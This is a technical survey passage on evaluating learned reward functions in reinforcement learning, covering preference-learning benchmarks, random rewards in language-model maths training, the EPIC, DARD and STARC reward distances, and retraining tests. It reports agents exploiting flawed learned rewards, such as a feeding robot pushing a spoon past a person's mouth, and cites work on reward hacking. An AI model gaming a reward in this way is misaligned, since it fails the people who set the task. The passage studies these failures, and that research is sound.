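Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, responded by collecting new data from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite. They note that most earlier work on offline preference learning had used D4RL. Some researchers had already built datasets with the survival instinct in mind, but had tested them with 100 preferences or fewer. Choi, Jung and colleagues mostly use 500 or 1,000.

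Their main datasets contain the stored experience of agents trained with SAC, so they mix behaviour from different stages of training. If the recordings also keep Meta-World's usual fixed length, they have neither the uniformly good behaviour nor the link between length and quality that helped agents trained on wrong rewards perform well in D4RL.

The paper's method, LiRE, places each new segment in a ranked list by binary search, comparing it first with a segment in the middle and then with one in the half where it belongs. With 500 answers, LiRE can rank about 240 segments and derive about 5,700 pairs, while the standard method gets one pair per answer. LiRE also changes the Bradley-Terry formula to use the summed rewards instead of their exponentials. The table gives success rates in per cent over six seeds, with IQL as the offline algorithm and 500 preferences.

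| Task | True reward | Standard preference learning | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 93.4 | 10.3 | 51.5 |
| Press a button from above | 88.3 | 9.6 | 67.2 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 56.3 | 0.1 | 79.1 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 78.8 | 24.8 | 49.1 |
| Open a drawer | 100.0 | 98.1 | 99.4 |

In the first four tasks, the choice of reward learner makes a large difference. This is a clear improvement over Hopper's medium data, where a constant reward could beat every learned one. In the task with the wall, LiRE's learned reward led to better performance than the true reward, so the true reward isn't an upper limit.

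The comparison still has no row for a zero or constant reward. The standard method almost always fails behind the wall, which shows that a badly learned reward can fail there, but other useless rewards might not. The missing row matters most for the drawer, where both methods score almost 100 and a constant reward might too. Li and colleagues found that ATAC, trained on their own recordings with a reward of zero, opened the drawer 35% of the time.

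Other recent work could use the same check. The crowd-labelled walking datasets of Yuan and colleagues and the Walker2d experiments in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both involve learning from fixed recordings of robots that can fall. Once the data are available, training an algorithm with zero reward needs only computing time and no labels.

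### Random rewards in language models

Researchers have met a similar problem when training language models on mathematics problems, where a program normally gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues gave random rewards to the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, so correct rewards added only 7.7 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition. One explanation is clipping, a limit on how far each update can change the model, which may strengthen habits the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Another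 explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during its original training. The Qwen model could reproduce the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave consistent gains on a clean test, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes as newly generated arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Contamination may not be the whole explanation, since *Checking the Checkers* also cites gains in models outside the Qwen family and considers the question open. It adds that a test older than the model can make any reward look useful.

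## Measuring the learned reward instead of the agent's return

A wrong-reward control tests the benchmark, but it doesn't measure how close a learned reward is to the true one. The agent's return doesn't measure this either, because it also depends on how well reinforcement learning optimises the learned reward. A good reward can produce a low return if that optimisation fails, and a poor reward can produce a high one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user likes A best and C least, but the algorithm learns that A is best and that C is better than B. The agent still goes to A and gets a perfect score. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C instead of B.

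On a benchmark, the researcher has both the true reward and the learned one and can compare them directly. Subtracting one from the other is misleading, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. The difference can be large between rewards that favour the same policies, such as R and 1,000R, and tiny between rewards that favour opposite policies, such as 0.001R and −0.001R.

### EPIC

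Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) compares two reward functions by removing differences that can't affect which policy is best and then correlating what is left.

One such difference is potential shaping. A designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the potential rises towards a goal, the agent gets a bonus for approaching it and loses that bonus when it retreats. Over an endless episode, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't influence this amount, so the best policy stays the same.

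To remove shaping, EPIC puts each reward into a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently. If m is the average potential, shaping changes the four terms as follows:

| Term | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S′) | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
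| −R(s, A, S′) | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γR(S, A, S′) | γm − γ²m |

The changes add up to zero, so a reward has the same canonical form with and without shaping.

The researcher then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change ρ. The EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

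| Correlation ρ | Distance D | Relation between the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | equivalent on the sampled transitions |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | very similar |
| 0 | 0.71 | uncorrelated |
| −1 | 1 | opposite |

A distance of 0.71 is therefore already as bad as an unrelated reward.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, which is the true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

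regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward. K is at least 1 and measures how much more often either best policy makes any given transition than that transition appears in the sample. If every true reward is 1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, no policy's return can fall more than 200 below the best possible return. The bound is then at least 1,600D, so it is informative only when the distance D is below 0.125.

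EPIC is especially simple to compute when the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, because the canonical form is then the reward minus its average. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to evaluate rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The EPIC distance then depends only on the ordinary correlation between CLIP's scores and the true reward for reaching the goal.

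### A constant that reverses the best behaviour

Suppose the learned reward is R + c. The constant adds c + γc − c − γc = 0 to the canonical form, so the EPIC distance between R and R + c is 0. Shaping gives the same result, because a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state adds c to each step.

Gleave and colleagues assume that episodes never end, which makes the constant harmless. It is also harmless at a fixed horizon, because it adds the same amount to every return, but it is not harmless in a variable-horizon environment.

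In Knox and colleagues' grid delivery task, an ordinary move earns −1 and arriving earns 50. The table shows the returns for an agent one step from the destination, with γ = 0.99 and c = 2.

| Reward | Arrives now | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| R | 50 | −100 |
| R + 2, episode ends on arrival | 52 | 100 |
| R + 2, time continues after arrival and each step earns 2 | 250 | 100 |

If reaching the destination ends the episode, an agent trained on the learned reward R + 2 should avoid the destination forever, even though that reward's EPIC distance from R is zero. Preference learners can easily make this error because comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the added constant.

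In CartPole and MountainCar, the true reward is the same on every step, so its canonical form is 0 everywhere and the correlation is undefined.

Both problems are solved by adding absorbing steps with a true reward of 0 to the sample, as Knox and colleagues did for preferences. For example, a learned reward might add 2 to the true reward at every step outside the absorbing state. With the absorbing steps in the sample, the two rewards differ by more than a constant or shaping, so the distance between them is above 0.

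Even at a fixed horizon, shaping can change which policy is best when episodes are short. After T steps, it leaves a term γ^T·Φ(s_T) in the return, which depends on the agent's final state. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ^T is about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps but 0.61 after 50, so an agent in a 50-step task might get a higher return by finishing in a high-potential state than by doing the task.

### What DARD and STARC change

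EPIC draws the next state S′ independently of the current state s, so it evaluates the learned reward on moves that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contain no such move, so the learned reward for it is arbitrary.

Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps EPIC's correlation but takes next states from a model of the environment:

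C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. Only the last term can still contain an impossible move, and that move is usually close to a possible one.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on a version of Reacher. The table uses transitions from random actions and averages over five runs.

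| Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True reward with shaping, random noise on impossible moves | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned by regression on reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order, and DARD ranks them correctly. But a difference of 0.014 in DARD corresponds to a loss of about 50 points, so DARD distance poorly predicts the size of the loss.

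DARD also loses EPIC's ability to compare rewards for an environment whose physics will later change. According to Wulfe and colleagues, DARD works badly when all nearby moves have almost the same reward, as happens when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes one more irrelevant difference. If an action has a random outcome, only its average reward affects which policy is best. Paying 1 for each of two equally likely outcomes is equivalent to paying 0 for one and 2 for the other, but EPIC and DARD may report a distance between these rewards. One canonical form that Skalse and colleagues propose is

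C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is drawn from the outcomes of action a, and V is the value function of any fixed policy, such as a random one. The remaining steps divide each canonical reward by its size and measure the distance between the results.

In finite environments, a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies' returns. EPIC has no such lower bound, and its upper bound measures regret relative to the size of the rewards, which can be misleading when rewards are large but all policies earn similar returns. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a STARC distance as its standard measure for this kind of theory.

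Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The distance between rewards had a correlation with regret of 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Measuring size and distance differently lowered EPIC's correlation to 0.052.

The advantage is less clear where STARC has to be estimated from samples. In the standard Reacher environment, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy of itself. The correct distance is 0, but their estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. They got 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for a reversed one. The order is right, and they argue that this is enough for ranking rewards. But a researcher with a single learned reward and an estimate of 0.90 couldn't tell whether the reward was perfect or mediocre.

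### Training new agents on the finished reward

Researchers can also freeze the learned reward, train a new agent on it from scratch and score that agent by the true reward. Gleave and colleagues did this in PointMaze, where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They also trained agents in a second maze with the wall moved. The new agents' returns are averages over nine runs, and the distances come from the first maze.

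| Reward | EPIC distance | Agent trained alongside the reward | New agent, same maze | New agent, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.03 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.06 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state | 0.40 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.89 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

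A benchmark that scored only the agents trained alongside AIRL's two rewards would have counted both rewards as successes, but new agents trained on them failed even in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable only for the transitions the original agents made. Fu and colleagues, however, had some success reusing an AIRL reward on a damaged robot, so the original agent's return doesn't show whether a particular reward will transfer. The EPIC distances separate the usable rewards from the others in both mazes.

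McKinney and colleagues tested preference learning in the same way. In their Half-Cheetah experiment, letting the original agent practise longer between queries improved that agent but worsened the learned reward. Practice time was the only planned difference between settings. Every setting used 2,000 comparisons, and for each one they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward.

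They attribute the result to the segments the teacher compared. These ranged from bad to good when practice totalled one million steps, but most were already good when it totalled eight million, so the reward model had little of the information an untrained agent needs about the transition from bad behaviour to good.

In a second experiment, an agent on a 20 × 20 grid earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. When the learned reward came from a single network, some new agents did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. McKinney and colleagues found that single networks gave some rarely visited states very high rewards by accident, and averaging reduced these errors. The original agents' returns were nearly the same with one network or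 five, so a standard benchmark would have shown no benefit from using five.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results for a method that uses feedback to correct an imperfect reward. New agents trained on the repaired reward came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance fell when the new agent trained for many more steps than the researchers used to repair the reward. Retraining scores should therefore be reported with the number of training steps.

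A termination leak can inflate a retraining score too, though not in Half-Cheetah, where episodes always run to the time limit.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

A check that takes less compute is to hold back some of the teacher's answers and count how many the learned reward predicts. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show how misleading this can be in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They recorded an expert with varying amounts of random action, and a simulated teacher compared the recordings. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons. The researchers then tested it on 1,770 comparisons between other recordings and used it to train agents for a million steps, with three runs per task.

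| Task | Correct predictions on test data | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding: bring a spoon to a person's mouth | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching: scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The bad agents scored higher than the good ones under the learned rewards, so reinforcement learning did not cause the failure. In the feeding task, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while the agent trained on the true reward scored 124 under it.

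In nearly all the feeding robot's recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the distance still to go and the signed difference in position gave almost the same ranking. The model learned the signed difference, which keeps improving after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't correct this. There are exactly 52,326 pairs among 324 recordings, so the data may have been less varied than the 52,326 comparisons suggest.

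Mistakes by the teacher made the problem worse without lowering the test score much. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out answers produced worse agents than models with 98.5%.

The same paper supports the seals rule that observations should contain everything the reward depends on. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food in the feeding task, the success rate with a learned reward fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The task was still solvable, since an agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without that information, but the reward model could no longer learn what the teacher was judging.

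#### Why a small error can cost the whole return

A low average error can hide a serious fault. Suppose a good policy gets a true reward of 1 per step, while one useless move has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 2. If that move makes up one in 1,000 steps of the data and the learned reward is correct on all the others, the average error is only 0.002. An agent trained on the learned reward will repeat the move forever if it can, and will get no true reward. If the move makes up one in a million steps, the average error is a thousand times smaller, but the agent behaves just as badly.

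With a fixed dataset, a small enough error does rule this out. The learned reward has to overrate the move by more than 1 to make it attractive. If the move makes up one in 1,000 steps, that requires an average error above 0.001. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any given error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. They call this an error-regret mismatch and find that it can persist when the agent is penalised for departing from a reference policy.

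*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds regret by the error in the estimated values multiplied by a factor that grows when the data cover the best policy's behaviour poorly. If the best policy makes some choice 100 times as often as it appears in the data, that factor can be ten times as large as with perfect coverage. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that reward models should be judged by the value of the resulting policy, not only by their prediction error on the original data.

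Good coverage isn't always enough, though. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a cycle of three states, in which one state gives a reward of −1 but leads to another that gives M. A teacher who considers the future rates the −1 state highly because of where it leads. If the data connect all the states, the reward that best fits this teacher's answers equals each state's long-term value plus a constant. An agent that maximises this learned reward stays in the −1 state and earns −1 per step. If M = 10 and the agent has a one-in-ten chance per step of moving from the start to the −1 state, the best policy averages 0.75 per step. The error comes from the assumption about how the teacher judges, so collecting more of the same answers doesn't help.

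### Choosing what to compare

Direct comparison also has a coverage problem, which Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to expose. Mirage equals PointMaze's true reward except near one remote point, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random actions and 0.00005 on an expert's transitions, because neither policy went near that point often enough. On transitions from a mixture of the two policies, the distance was 0.397. New agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, about as badly as those trained on AIRL's worse reward.

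They recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions, but it is hard to know in advance which ones an agent will find. When Tien and colleagues measured EPIC distances on their training data, rewards learned from noisy answers appeared closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect answers. The order reversed on the transitions that agents made during reinforcement learning. Collecting those transitions requires training an agent, which EPIC was meant to avoid.

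The sample can also contain too few transitions to estimate the averages in the canonical form. On a 10 × 10 grid there are at least 10,000 combinations of a start, an action and a destination, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add more averages to EPIC's canonical form to make it less sensitive to missing transitions. They report that their distance is better at recognising rewards inferred from the same agent's behaviour. They also object that STARC needs a value function, which can take as much computation to obtain as training a policy.

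EPIC takes much less computation than training new agents. Gleave and colleagues computed a rough version of one set of comparisons in 17 seconds and the full version in under two hours, while McKinney and colleagues needed 50 new agents for each setting. But the two tests can disagree. On a 10 × 10 grid, McKinney and colleagues found that longer practice increased the EPIC distance without making new agents noticeably worse. A reward can be wrong in places that don't matter for the task, so a researcher with enough computing power to run both tests should report both.

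All these distances need a true reward for comparison. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them for datasets that include the true reward. If nobody has written the objective down as a reward function, the distances can't be computed, though a person can still judge a newly trained agent by watching it.

Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a substitute reward to a large set of human judgements. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the substitute, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. Someone still has to establish how close the substitute is to the true reward. They also suggest comparing rewards from several methods and trusting a large group of rewards that agree. This works only if the methods make different mistakes, and reward models trained on the same feeding recordings could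 all learn to reward moving the spoon past the mouth.
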